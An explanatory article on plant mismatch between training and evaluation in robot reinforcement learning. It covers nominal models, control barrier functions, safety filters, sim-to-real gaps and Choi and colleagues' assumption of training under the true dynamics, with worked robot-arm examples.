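# Plant mismatch between training and evaluation in robot reinforcement learning

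## What are a plant, a model of it and a safe policy?

In control engineering, a plant is the physical system that a controller acts on. A robot's plant comprises its body, its motors and the physics of whatever it touches. Researchers now train many robot controllers by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with most of the trials run in a simulator. The robot that later runs the controller, or the second simulator used to test it, seldom behaves exactly like the training simulator. This difference between the training plant and the test plant is called plant mismatch. It matters for safety because a controller that keeps a robot within its limits on one plant can break them on another. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2020) assume that their simulated walking robot trains under its true dynamics,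 then test it on a plant with different dynamics.

### The plant and its equations

*What is a plant in the context of this class?* (Soto, 2008) uses cruise control as an example. The motion of the car is the plant, and the cruise control system modifies that motion to hold a set speed. A plant's state, x, is the list of numbers, usually positions and speeds, that together with the inputs determines what happens next. The input, u, is whatever the controller can set directly, such as a motor's torque. A policy is a rule that gives an input for every state; control engineers would call it a controller.

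Many robots obey equations of the form

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

where x' is the rate at which the state changes. The function f describes how the plant moves with no input at all, and g describes how strongly the input acts on each part of the state.

Take a robot arm with one moving joint, an elbow, which is lowering a load. The forearm is half a metre long and so light that its own mass hardly counts. The state consists of the forearm's angle below the horizontal, θ, and its downward speed of rotation, ω. The input u is the motor's upward torque in newton-metres. Newton's laws give

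θ' = ω

ω' = 19.6 cos θ − (4/m)u

where m is the mass of the load in kilograms. The terms without u make up f. The factor −4/m belongs to g, and it shrinks as the load grows: the same torque does less to slow a heavier load.

### Nominal model, training plant and evaluation plant

Suppose the designer expects loads of 1 kg and sets m = 1 in the controller's equations. These equations are the nominal model, the controller's approximate description of the plant. The arm, real or simulated, is then trained with a 2 kg load. The arm with this load is the training plant, because its motion generates the data from which the policy learns. After training, researchers test the finished policy on the arm with a 3 kg load. The arm with that load is the evaluation plant.

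The gap between 1 kg and 2 kg is model error, the difference between the nominal model and the training plant. Learning can reduce it, since the forearm responds less to the motor in every trial than the 1 kg equations predict. The gap between 2 kg and 3 kg is plant mismatch, which the training data don't reveal. A policy can therefore correct its model error perfectly and still face a plant mismatch of any size. The two differences can also have opposite signs. If the researchers give the arm 1 kg instead of 3 kg at evaluation, the nominal model fits the evaluation plant exactly, and the correction the policy learned for 2 kg is wrong.

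*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) splits the true dynamics into a known nominal part and an unknown part to learn from data. It gives the mass distribution of a carried payload as an example of something a robot may not know in advance. The data can reveal the unknown part only of the plant that produced them. In a simulation study, the nominal model and the training plant are easy to confuse because both are software. *safe-control-gym* (2021), a set of benchmark tasks, keeps them separate by giving the controller symbolic equations as prior knowledge and using a physics engine to move the robot.

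The literature uses these terms more loosely. Choi and colleagues use "model-plant mismatch" for what is called model error above. *Rapid Mismatch Estimation via Neural Network Informed Variational Inference* (2025) likewise treats an unknown heavy object held by a robot arm as an extra "mismatch" torque added to the nominal dynamics, and estimates the object's mass and centre of mass while the arm moves.

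*Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (2026) shows plant mismatch on a real robot arm. A policy that had learned its motion from demonstrations had to pour with an unknown payload of 0.85 kg, which it had not been trained on. A low-level controller turned the policy's motion into forces. With a soft controller, the arm strayed from its path and hit the table in all three trials. With a stiff controller, it failed in two of the three. With a controller that adjusted its stiffness and gravity compensation during the task, it succeeded in all three. Three trials per controller is very few, but the policy was the same throughout, so a badly learned motion alone cannot explain the failures.

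### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the policy is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers. A trial starts the robot in some state. At each step the policy sends the plant an input, the plant moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a score, which for the arm might be higher the closer the load is to its target. After a batch of trials the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that inputs followed by high total reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats. The aim is the largest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The basic procedure needs no equations for the plant, only a record of states, inputs and rewards. It also adapts the policy to every detail of the training plant that affects the score, including details peculiar to that plant.

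Most trials run in simulation because training needs so many of them. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On a physical robot, that would mean months of continuous operation, with mechanical wear, falls and a person standing by to reset the machine. Simulated falls do no damage, and simulators can run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, which cut training time to minutes in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025). However, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) observe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that simulators usually cannot replicate the real world exactly.

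### Two forms of safety constraint

Reward alone does not make a policy safe, so researchers add a constraint, commonly in one of two forms.

One form limits accumulated cost. The designer defines a cost c that is positive whenever something undesirable happens, and requires

E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E is the average over many trials and d is the limit. Let the arm incur a cost of 1 for every time step in which the forearm turns faster than 1 radian per second, and set d = 2. A policy that breaks the speed limit for 40 steps in 5 trials out of 100, and never in the other 95, has an average cost of exactly 2 and satisfies the constraint. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) accordingly calls the guarantee statistical: it bounds an average and does not forbid any single violation.

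The other form defines a set of safe states that the robot must never leave. For the arm, these are the states with ω at or below 1. This form is much stricter, but the two coincide when d = 0 because, as *SB-TRPO* (2025) points out, a policy with an expected cost of zero also avoids the unsafe states if costs are never negative. Brunke and colleagues place a third form between the two, which requires the constraint to hold with at least a stated probability.

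Under any of these definitions, a policy is safe only with respect to a particular plant, so a description of a policy as safe is incomplete unless it names the plant. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the expected cost as a function of both the policy and the dynamics, and applies the limit d under the true dynamics, which the learner does not know. The same network can satisfy the limit with 2 kg in the hand and exceed it with 3 kg.

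### Control barrier functions and safety filters

A robot that must never leave a set of states needs some warning before it reaches the edge. A control barrier function supplies one. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the safe states and negative elsewhere, and for every safe state at least one available input must satisfy

h' ≥ −αh

where h' is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh.) For the arm, take h = 1 − ω, the margin left below the speed limit.

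The condition limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero. With α = 5 and the forearm turning at 0.8 radians per second, h is 0.2 and may fall no faster than 1 per second. At h = 0.02 the limit is 0.1 per second, and at zero h may not fall at all. If the condition holds throughout, h stays at or above the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Simulators and digital controllers advance in discrete steps, and for these *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent rule that each new value of h must be at least a fixed fraction of the previous one.

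*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a system stays inside a set exactly when h' ≥ 0 everywhere on the boundary. Some later methods required h' ≥ 0 throughout the set, which is safe but needlessly strict, since the arm could then never speed up. The term −αh lets the state approach the boundary, but more slowly the closer it gets. If the state slips outside the safe set, h becomes negative, so −αh is positive and the condition forces h to rise again. Ames and colleagues count this as a practical advantage, because noise and modelling errors may push a real system out of the set. The recovery depends on the plant actually obeying the inequality.

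A safety filter between the policy and the motors replaces each input that the policy proposes with the nearest input that satisfies the condition h' ≥ −αh. A proposed input that already satisfies it passes through unchanged. Because u enters the dynamics linearly, finding the nearest input is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem that a computer can solve in every control cycle.

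Suppose the forearm is horizontal, turning at 0.8 radians per second with the 2 kg load. Then

h' = −ω' = (4/m)u − 19.6

and the filter must keep this at or above −1. The upward torque therefore has to be at least 4.65m, or 9.3 newton-metres for m = 2. A proposal of 10 passes. The filter raises a proposal of 8 to 9.3.

The bound contains m. A sensor can measure ω, and so h, without any knowledge of the load, but the filter also needs h' for an input that the motor has not yet applied, and predicting h' requires f and g. A filter with the 1 kg nominal model computes a bound of 4.65 and lets the proposal of 8 through. Choi and colleagues say that methods of this type "heavily rely on accurate knowledge of the system model". *LBA-CBF* (2026) addresses this difficulty by having its filter evaluate the condition under different candidate models, since a robot's payload, contacts, terrain friction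 and aerodynamic loads can all change while it works.

Some newer methods for constructing functions like h do not need explicit equations. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) compare seven methods in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. Five need a model of the dynamics, and two can learn from a simulator's behaviour without access to its equations. The learned function still depends on the simulator's dynamics, because they shape the training data, and Wang and colleagues warn that functions trained in simulation can become less reliable on physical robots.

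Not every policy keeps its filter after training. Yang and colleagues filtered a humanoid robot's actions only in simulation, added a reward for staying clear of the boundary, and then ran the policy on the real robot with no filter. The robot climbed stairs and avoided obstacles. In such a design, safe behaviour on the new plant depends on the learned policy alone.

### Where simulated and real dynamics differ

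When the training plant is a simulation and the evaluation plant is a real robot, plant mismatch takes the form of the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of its causes and remedies, describe many separate gaps, some of them in cameras and other sensors. The main ones in the dynamics and the hardware are these:

| Source | Typical simulator | Real robot |
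|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rigid bodies that touch at points | Materials deform; surfaces stick, slip and separate |
| Friction | A simplified law with fixed coefficients | Friction varies with speed, surface and wear |
| Actuators | Motors deliver the commanded torque at once | Motors lag and gears have play; a drained battery lowers the maximum torque |
| Delay | Near-perfect communication | Electronics add latency; messages arrive late or not at all |
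| Mass and inertia | Fixed values from a design file | Values are hard to measure and can change over time |

The arm's unexpected load belongs in the last row and is one of the easier cases to describe, because it takes only one number. A contact that slips when the simulator predicts it will stick is harder to describe, because it changes the form of the equations as well as their coefficients.

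Aljalbout and colleagues separate this gap in the dynamics from the performance gap, the difference between the total reward a policy earns in simulation and in reality. A policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors and then do badly on the robot. It can also transfer well from an inaccurate simulator if it tolerates the differences. Domain randomization aims to produce this tolerance by training the policy on many simulated plants with randomly drawn parameters. But reward is a poor proxy for safety. Unless the reward depends on speed, an arm that sets its load down on target earns the same reward for reaching the target whether or not its forearm exceeded the speed limit on the way.

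## What does it mean to train under the true dynamics?

Choi and colleagues presented their method at Robotics: Science and Systems in July 2020. In Remark 4, at the end of their account of the training procedure, they write that during training "it is assumed that the robot operates under the true plant dynamics". They add that the policy also works well when "the true plant in the evaluation" differs from the one in training.

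The paper therefore has two true plants, and neither is a physical robot. The true dynamics, as opposed to the nominal model, are whatever moves the robot, in reality or in a simulator. Remark 4 means that the training data come from the plant whose model error the policy has to correct. This holds even if the plant is unrealistic or the policy never runs on it after training.

Robot learning has changed a great deal since 2020, so the paper is not a guide to current practice. It is still a useful historical starting point because Choi and colleagues wrote down a premise that later papers often leave unstated.

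### How the method corrects the nominal model

The simulated robot has to walk across stepping stones, and the safety constraint is that each foot lands on the next stone. Choi and colleagues express this with two control barrier functions of the swinging foot's position. Take one of them and call it B. A motor's torque changes the foot's acceleration, so the torque appears only after B has gone through two differentiations. Control engineers call this number the relative degree. For a relative degree of two, the barrier condition becomes

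B'' + k₁B' + k₀B ≥ 0

where the designer chooses the constants k₀ and k₁. It does the same job as the condition h' ≥ −αh for the robot arm.

The controller sets the torques in two stages. A formula based on the nominal model first works out the torques that should keep the joints on a gait planned in advance. The formula leaves four numbers free, one for each motor, and these form the vector μ. The second stage chooses μ so that the robot meets its constraints. If the nominal model were exact, the controller could compute B'' for any μ it was considering. With an inexact model, the value on the plant is

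B'' = B̃'' + Δ₁(x) + Δ₂(x)μ

where B̃'' is the value that the nominal model predicts. The term Δ₁ is the part of the error that does not depend on μ, and Δ₂ is the error in how strongly μ acts. B and B' need no such correction, because they depend only on positions and speeds, which the robot can measure. A neural network supplies estimates b of Δ₁ and a of Δ₂, and the controller uses

B̂'' = B̃'' + b(x) + a(x)μ

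The robot arm example shows how these terms can be learned from samples of motion. Suppose again that the nominal model assumes a load of 1 kg while the arm holds 2 kg, with the forearm horizontal and turning at 0.8 radians per second. The arm's controller chooses the torque u directly, so u replaces μ, and h = 1 − ω needs to be differentiated only once. The nominal model predicts h' = 4u − 19.6, but the plant follows h' = 2u − 19.6. The correct values are therefore Δ₁ = 0 and Δ₂ = −2, which the learner is not given.

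Suppose the robot applies a torque of 8 newton-metres and reads the speed again 0.01 seconds later. The speed has risen from 0.800 to 0.836, so h has fallen from 0.200 to 0.164. Dividing the change in h by the elapsed time gives a measured h' of −3.6. In a second trial, the robot applies 10 newton-metres from the same state.

| Torque u | h' from the nominal model | Measured h' | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
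| 8 | 12.4 | −3.6 | −16 |
| 10 | 20.4 | 0.4 | −20 |

The first row fits both b = −16, a = 0 and the correct pair, b = 0, a = −2. Only the correct pair also fits the second row. With this correction, a safety filter requires 4u − 19.6 − 2u ≥ −1, or a torque of at least 9.3 newton-metres. This is the right bound for the 2 kg load, and the learner found it without using the equations of the loaded arm.

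Choi and colleagues point out that their training loss uses no information about the plant's dynamics. Computing it requires a formula for B, which the designer has, and a record of B' over time, from which numerical differentiation gives B''. The learner therefore needs samples from the true plant but not its equations. If the samples came from a different plant, the same calculation would recover the wrong correction.

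### From the estimates to a controller

At every control step, a quadratic program solves for the smallest μ that satisfies five constraints. Two are the barrier conditions. Two concern the foot on the ground. The ground can push the foot but not pull it, and the horizontal force may not exceed 0.8 times the vertical force, or the foot would slip. The fifth requires a control Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the robot has strayed from its planned gait, to fall at a minimum rate. The program can relax this last constraint for a penalty, but it can't relax the barrier conditions, so when the two conflict, the robot follows its gait less accurately in order to land on the stone.

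All five constraints depend on the robot's dynamics, and the network corrects all of them at once. Each correction consists of one number for b and four for a, so the network has 25 outputs. Its inputs are the 14 numbers of the robot's state and the minimum length of the next step.

The reward at each moment is the negative of a weighted sum of squared errors between measured quantities and the network's estimates of them, with a further penalty if the robot fails. Unusually for a walking robot, it does not reward covering ground. Training therefore drives the estimates towards the dynamics of the training plant, and no term in the reward refers to any other plant.

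Supervised learning can also fit such corrections. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues had already used it in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) to fit the same two terms for a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing platform. Choi and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning because the controller improves gradually as it explores the states that matter and one training process can cover several constraints, but they left open which approach is better.

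### The training setup

The robot is RABBIT, a 32 kg two-legged machine with five links that moves in a vertical plane. Choi and colleagues simulated it and gave the controller a nominal model with half the mass and inertia of the simulated plant. In a rigid-body model, doubling every mass and inertia also doubles the pull of gravity, so the unforced motion stays the same while each torque has half its former effect. This is therefore the same kind of error as the arm's unexpected 2 kg load.

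Choi and colleagues used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which trains one network to propose outputs and a second to predict the total reward that will follow. They added random noise to μ during training, which supplies the variety of inputs that the arm needed in its second trial. Each episode was ten walking steps over randomly spaced stones. The minimum step length averaged 35 cm, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the maximum was always 5 cm longer.

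The full method needed 133 episodes of training. Two simpler versions, which only had to walk on flat ground, needed 110 and 79. Each episode took about 34 seconds on a desktop processor, so the full training lasted about an hour and a quarter. It contained at most 1,330 walking steps, which would be 133,000 time steps even if each walking step lasted a full second. Learning a gait from scratch takes tens of millions. The difference is plausible because the network starts with a planned gait and a working controller and has to learn only the corrections.

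### A physical robot, or a simulator treated as one

Remark 4 refers to "training experiments or simulations", which can be read in two ways. The robot may train physically, in which case the true dynamics are those of the machine and the floor beneath it, or it may train in a simulator that the researchers treat as the robot, as Choi and colleagues did. Taylor and colleagues say their method can run in simulation, with the correct model withheld from the controller, or directly on hardware whose behaviour no available model describes accurately. They ran ten learning experiments on a simulated Segway, whose mass and electrical parameters they had changed by up to 15%, and three on a physical one. In each case, the Segway left the safe set under the original controller and stayed inside it under the corrected one.

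Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*, did the same for stepping stones. In simulation, they multiplied the inertia of the robot's limbs by ten without changing its mass. The uncorrected controller missed the permitted region by up to 2.0 cm, and the robot fell. After three episodes of learning, the largest miss was 0.3 cm. They then used the same nominal model on AMBER-3M, a physical biped 137 cm tall, where the model error came from joint friction and imperfect measurements of mass and inertia. The largest miss was 9.2 cm before learning and 1.9 cm after two episodes.

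The two tests used different stones and numbers of episodes, so the figures are not a controlled comparison. Still, a deliberately extreme error disturbed the simulated robot less than ordinary joint friction and imprecise measurements disturbed the real one. A learner in a simulator encounters only the errors that someone has included.

Hardware also limited what the robot could learn. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues note that a simulated robot can try many different inputs in similar states, but doing so on a physical biped is likely to damage it. They therefore did not try to separate the two error terms, and their network learned only the total error under the current controller. Because a new controller changes that total, they had to collect new data after every update.

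A physical robot can learn a whole gait when failures are easy to repair. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler et al., 2026) describes a four-legged robot that weighs 1.2 kg, draws its power from a wall socket and has legs that a laboratory can reprint when they break. Two quite different learning algorithms each taught it to walk in about an hour from physical experience alone, though the task had no safety constraint and the reward depended only on progress. Even here, the phrase "the true dynamics" is slightly idealised, because a robot that wears and heats up during training does not have quite the same dynamics at the end of the hour as at the start. Lupu and colleagues designed the robot for substantial wear, and they mention overheating as an effect that is difficult to model.

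An intermediate option is to collect only the safety-relevant data on the physical robot. In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) started with a humanoid robot that already had a walking policy. They recorded the real robot under this policy, trained a model of the difference between its expected and actual motion, and built a barrier-function layer on that model. The layer steered the robot around obstacles indoors and outdoors. The layer satisfied Remark 4 literally, even though the walking policy beneath it was a black box.

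### What a simulated "true plant" leaves untested

Treating a simulator as the robot leaves several matters open, most obviously the sim-to-real gap. In *Real-DRL* (2025), a policy trained in a simulator with randomized delays and forces could not keep a physical four-legged robot within its safety limits. *Real-DRL* attributes the failure to the sim-to-real gap and to effects that the randomization did not capture. However, the commanded speed had also changed, from 0.6 to 0.35 metres per second, so the dynamics may not be the only cause.

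Sensor noise is another open question, because numerical differentiation works well on a simulator's exact states but magnifies noise in real measurements. An error of 0.001 radians per second in one of the arm's two speed readings, taken 0.01 seconds apart, would shift the measured h' by 0.1. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to earlier experiments by Westenbroek and colleagues, who successfully trained a related method on physical hardware using accelerations estimated this way. Those experiments make the approach plausible on a real biped, but they did not test the approach itself.

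Training in a simulator does not show whether the same training would be safe on a physical robot. The constraints in Choi and colleagues' method apply to the finished controller, and the robot may break them repeatedly during training, while the estimates are still poor. Training a physical robot this way would need a separate safeguard.

The simulator can also differ from the nominal model in its parameter values alone or in its structure as well. RABBIT's nominal model and training plant had the same structure but different parameter values. *SimEX* (2026) uses a stricter setup, in which an AI coding agent works with one simulator to improve a robot's behaviour over repeated trials, and a second, independently written simulator represents the physical robot. The simulators have different physics code, contact calculations and system parameters, and the agent cannot inspect the second simulator's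 state or source code. The second simulator is still software, but the agent has to cope with differences that nobody chose individually.

### The companion assumptions

Choi and colleagues train on the true plant, but their method also depends on assumptions about how the nominal model relates to that plant.

Choi and colleagues assume that the true plant and the nominal model have the same relative degree, meaning that the input appears after the same number of differentiations in both. A slow motor can violate this assumption. If the arm's motor takes time to build up torque, a new command does not change the forearm's acceleration at once, so the command appears one derivative later than in the nominal model. A correction of the form b + au then has the wrong structure, whatever values the network learns. Choi and colleagues added a motor lag with a time constant of 0.004 seconds in every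 evaluation, though not in training, so strictly speaking their evaluation plants do not meet the assumption.

They also assume that the Lyapunov function designed for the nominal model remains valid for the plant, meaning that some input can still bring the robot back towards its gait. Taylor and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for barrier functions, that if the controller can keep a set safe on the nominal model, it can also keep that set safe on the plant. Suppose the arm's motor can deliver at most 12 newton-metres. At the speed limit, with the forearm horizontal, the motor needs 4.9 newton-metres per kilogram of load to stop the forearm from speeding up further. It can deliver the 9.8 newton-metres needed for the 2 kg load but not the 14.7 needed for 3 kg. With 3 kg, h is therefore no longer a control barrier function, even if the controller knows the load exactly.

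The last condition is a practical one, that the nominal controller must not fail on the plant before the learner has time to learn. Choi and colleagues call this requirement a primary drawback. They illustrate it with two more training runs, in which the plant was lighter than the nominal model instead of heavier. At a mass and inertia scale of 0.7, the nominal controller failed after one step, but the trained controller walked indefinitely within its safety and friction constraints. At a scale of 0.5, the nominal controller failed after 0.06 seconds, and training did not succeed.

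An episode of 0.06 seconds lasts six time steps of 0.01 seconds, all close to the starting position, so it contains very little to learn from. The direction of the error evidently matters as well as its size. When the plant is twice as heavy as the model, each torque has half the expected effect, and the nominal controller could walk several steps on average before it broke a constraint. The robot goes out of control almost immediately when the plant is half as heavy, because each torque then has twice the expected effect.

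These two results concern model error, not plant mismatch. Training was run separately at each scale, so the policy for 0.7 learned from a plant at 0.7. The results show how wrong the nominal model can be before learning fails, but not how a policy trained at one scale would behave at another.

### Why researchers make the assumption

The main argument for the assumption is that it separates two possible causes of failure. A policy may fail because it never learned the correction, or because it learned the correction for one plant and then ran on another. If training and testing always used different plants, researchers could not tell from a bad result which had happened. The policy that failed at 0.5 had trained on the plant it was meant to control, so Choi and colleagues could rule out transfer and trace the problem to the early collapse of the nominal controller.

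In a simulator, researchers also know the exact dynamics. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, in experiments structured much like those of Choi and colleagues. The learner had to balance a pole on a cart. The simulated cart had a mass of 1.0 and the pole a mass of 0.1, but the researchers deliberately set these to 1.5 and 0.05 in the nominal model. They compared the learner with a controller that had the exact dynamics, and the learner earned a comparable reward after about ten episodes. This comparison isn't possible on a physical robot, because nobody has its exact equations.

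Simulation also makes it practical to repeat an experiment many times. *SimEX* gives this as the reason for its second simulator, since comparing learning speed takes more runs than can reasonably be done on hardware. Zhou and colleagues ran each of their methods 100 times. With a learned correction and an ordinary barrier condition, the cart stayed within its limits throughout training in 19 runs. Adding a margin for the remaining error raised this to all 100. For a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, the number of safe runs rose from 0 to 98. A handful of trials on one machine could hardly have measured these differences as well.

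However, this argument justifies the assumption only as a way to study learning. A claim that a robot will be safe outside the experiment requires separate evidence that its plant is close enough to the training plant. More repetitions on the training plant cannot provide this evidence.

### Later forms of the assumption

Few recent papers state the premise as directly as Remark 4, but it still appears in other forms. Zhou and colleagues train the robot in a simulator with the "ground-truth" parameters and measure safety on the same simulated plant. They also compute their safety margin from prediction errors recorded on that plant. They leave physical robots to future work.

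*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) uses a weaker form of the premise. The policy trains in many simulated environments. A second network uses recent experience to infer a latent embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises which environment the policy is in, and the policy adjusts its actions accordingly. The real environment has to fall within the range of environments from which the training simulations come, but it does not have to match any one simulation.

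Han and Feng pair this with a premise that training has succeeded, so that the policy meets its cost limit d in simulation. Their first safety theorem rests on both. From the two premises together they conclude that the policy would meet the limit in the real environment if it knew the correct embedding. The theorem then bounds the harm from not knowing it exactly:

expected cost ≤ d + L·ε(N)

Here ε(N) is the average error of the embedding after N samples from the real environment, and L limits how fast the cost can change as the embedding changes. More samples shrink the second term but don't affect the first, which holds only if the real plant was within the training range and the policy was safe there. Choi and colleagues train on the true plant, while Han and Feng train on a range of plants that includes it.

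Han and Feng also assume that quantities they calibrate in simulation bound their real counterparts with a certain probability, and they use this assumption to decide how cautious the policy should be at first. They test deployment in 64 new simulated environments, some deliberately outside the training distribution. These tests cover cases that the theorem does not, but none uses a real vehicle or robot.

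In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) replace the premise about the simulator with a different one. They use a simulator to generate new policies but not to judge whether they are safe. They assume instead that an older, safe policy is already running in the real setting, and they use recordings of it to estimate what a new policy would cost on the true plant before it has ever run there. The estimate is a weighted average of the recorded costs. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the actions in a recording, the costs that follow count double. The new policy replaces the old one only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the limit.

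A poor simulator then makes the test slower to pass but does not weaken the guarantee. The new policy must not act too differently from the old one, or the weights become too large to be useful. The true dynamics now enter at the test instead of in training, and they must stay the same throughout. If the plant changes permanently after the recordings, the bound does not apply to the changed plant.

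## Why test the policy on a different plant?

If a policy was trained on the true dynamics, in the sense of Remark 4, researchers could run its final test on the same plant. This was once normal practice. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) observed that much research tested policies in exactly the environment where they had trained, and that such policies often performed badly after even slight changes to it. Researchers now add a second plant for several reasons, and a plant that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

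### What the training plant can show

A test on the training plant shows whether learning worked, but researchers also need to repeat the training, because one good run may be luck. *PhySA* (2026) tests a reward design for smoother humanoid movement. In one run, the design reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with standard training. In a replication with three runs in the same simulator, the average reduction was 7.2%, which was not statistically significant. In a different physics engine, the part of a simulator that computes motion and contact, the reduction was 2.2%. The smaller reduction is poor evidence of a failure to transfer, because the original simulator had shown no reliable effect.

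The score on the training plant is also the baseline for later tests. *UniLab* (2026) trains one policy in each of two physics engines and runs each policy in both engines without retraining. Each policy is scored with the reward definition used in its training, so a change in its score reflects the change of engine.

### Checking for a fit to one simulator

The most common reason to test on a second plant is to check that the policy has not merely fitted the details of one simulator. *GBC* (2025), for example, trained a humanoid policy in the simulator Isaac Sim and took its success in another, MuJoCo, as confirmation that it had not overfitted to Isaac Sim. This conclusion holds only for features that differ between the two simulators. If both treat the robot's legs as perfectly rigid, a policy that depends on rigid legs will succeed in both.

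A test of how a change of physics engine affects a policy should keep the robot the same. In *SKooP* (2026), a four-legged robot learned to move on its hind legs in Isaac Gym and was then run in MuJoCo. The robot was commanded not to move forwards or sideways. At the same floor friction, it followed this command about equally well in both engines, but its mean squared error in turning speed rose from 0.17 in Isaac Gym to 0.50 in MuJoCo. The inertia of the motors' rotors was also set to zero during training in Isaac Gym. That value causes failure in MuJoCo, so the MuJoCo tests used a positive one. Even a simple change of engine can therefore require a change of parameters. Some of the tests in *PhySA* had a larger problem of this kind because they changed the engine and the robot's body together, so they could not separate the two effects.

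### Imitating changes after training

After training, a robot may pick up a load, or its parts may wear. Choi and colleagues added weight to their walking robot's torso both to represent a payload and to test the policy on "an unfamiliar kind of uncertainty". The most informative plant for this purpose is the training simulator with one realistic change, since a new physics engine would only make a failure harder to explain.

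A payload is easy to simulate because it mainly changes mass and balance, but wear is harder. Aljalbout and colleagues note that wear can alter stiffness, play in the gears and vibration, while temperature affects motors, sensors and batteries. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, simulates part of this by steadily weakening a robot's motors to 80% of their strength over 1,000 time steps. By contrast, *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) includes a test in which the robot's torso grows and shrinks along a sine wave. This may measure general tolerance to change, but it does not predict how any real machine will age.

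### Standing in for the real robot

Sometimes the second plant replaces a robot that is unavailable or too risky to use. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an arm whose high torques could break the object it is handling, something nearby or the arm itself. Isolating the robot reduces the risk, but then a robot that will work around people trains without them. Held and colleagues instead start the robot in its new setting with a low torque limit and raise the limit only as far as the observed rate of safety violations allows.

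A simulator that stands in for the robot needs to resemble that robot as closely as possible, whether or not it differs from the training simulator. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) checks the resemblance by starting each policy from the same 20 configurations in simulation and in reality. On all four tasks, policies that did better in simulation also tended to do better on the robot.

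A safety test needs a simulator that predicts accurate values as well as the right ranking. In *SimFoundry* (2026), three policies stacked dishes with real success rates of 100%, 100% and 40%, but simulated rates of 34%, 64% and 0%. The correlation was 0.88, although three policies are very few for such an estimate. A simulator like this could help a researcher choose between policies, but it could not show whether a policy meets a fixed limit on accumulated cost.

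A neural network can predict a robot's motion accurately and still not reproduce how a policy behaves. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines networks that learn to predict a four-legged robot's motion. One network, trained on 6 million steps from MuJoCo, predicted new MuJoCo data better than an earlier published network did. The audit also required, under a criterion set in advance, that a policy known to walk in MuJoCo walk inside the network. The policy fell in 15.5% of episodes in the new network, although it walked in the earlier, less accurate one.

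A stand-in model that predicts success for a policy that fails is more dangerous than one that predicts failure for a policy that works. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a learned model predicted stable walking for a policy that failed badly in the simulator the model was meant to reproduce. Researchers should therefore test a stand-in with policies known to fail as well as policies known to work.

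### How far the test-set analogy holds

*Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots* (2025) calls its first simulator the training domain, its second the validation domain and the real world the deployment domain. These terms resemble those used in supervised learning, where developers hold back part of their data and test the finished model on it.

The comparison is partly right, because both kinds of test withhold something from the learner and can expose a reliance on accidental details. Both also lose value when developers keep adjusting the system in response to the results. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes a pipeline for humanoid robots in which failures in a second or third simulator can lead to new randomization ranges and retraining. This is a sensible way to build a robot, but later success in those simulators is no longer independent evidence.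 *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) makes such tuning harder by testing in many automatically generated scenes.

The comparison with held-out data fails when the test conditions don't come from the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains that held-out data support a claim about average performance because they come from the same distribution as the training data. The claim covers only future data from that distribution. The stepping stones in Choi and colleagues' test are like held-out data because their spacing followed the same distribution as in training, but the extra torso weight is not, because the experimenters chose it.

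When researchers choose a test plant rather than sample it, the test plant does not share a distribution with the training plants or with the plants the policy will control in future use. Kirk and colleagues add that a test from a different source may be easier than the training data, so getting the same score in testing as in training does not prove that a policy generalises perfectly.

D'Amour and colleagues also found that models with equal scores on held-out data could behave very differently under changed conditions, even when the models differed only in the random seed used for training. One policy's success on a second plant is therefore weak evidence that another policy from the same training procedure will succeed there. Chen and colleagues train each method with five seeds in their main comparison tests.

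### Kinds of evaluation plant

The evaluation plant can be anything from the training simulator with one number changed to the physical robot. A simulated plant with a different structure falls between the two. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) uses such a plant, a MuJoCo model that includes the closed loops formed by the robot's linkages and converts commands for a reduced set of joints into commands for all of them. However, the policy trains again in MuJoCo by imitating behaviour learned in another simulator, so this is not a test without retraining.

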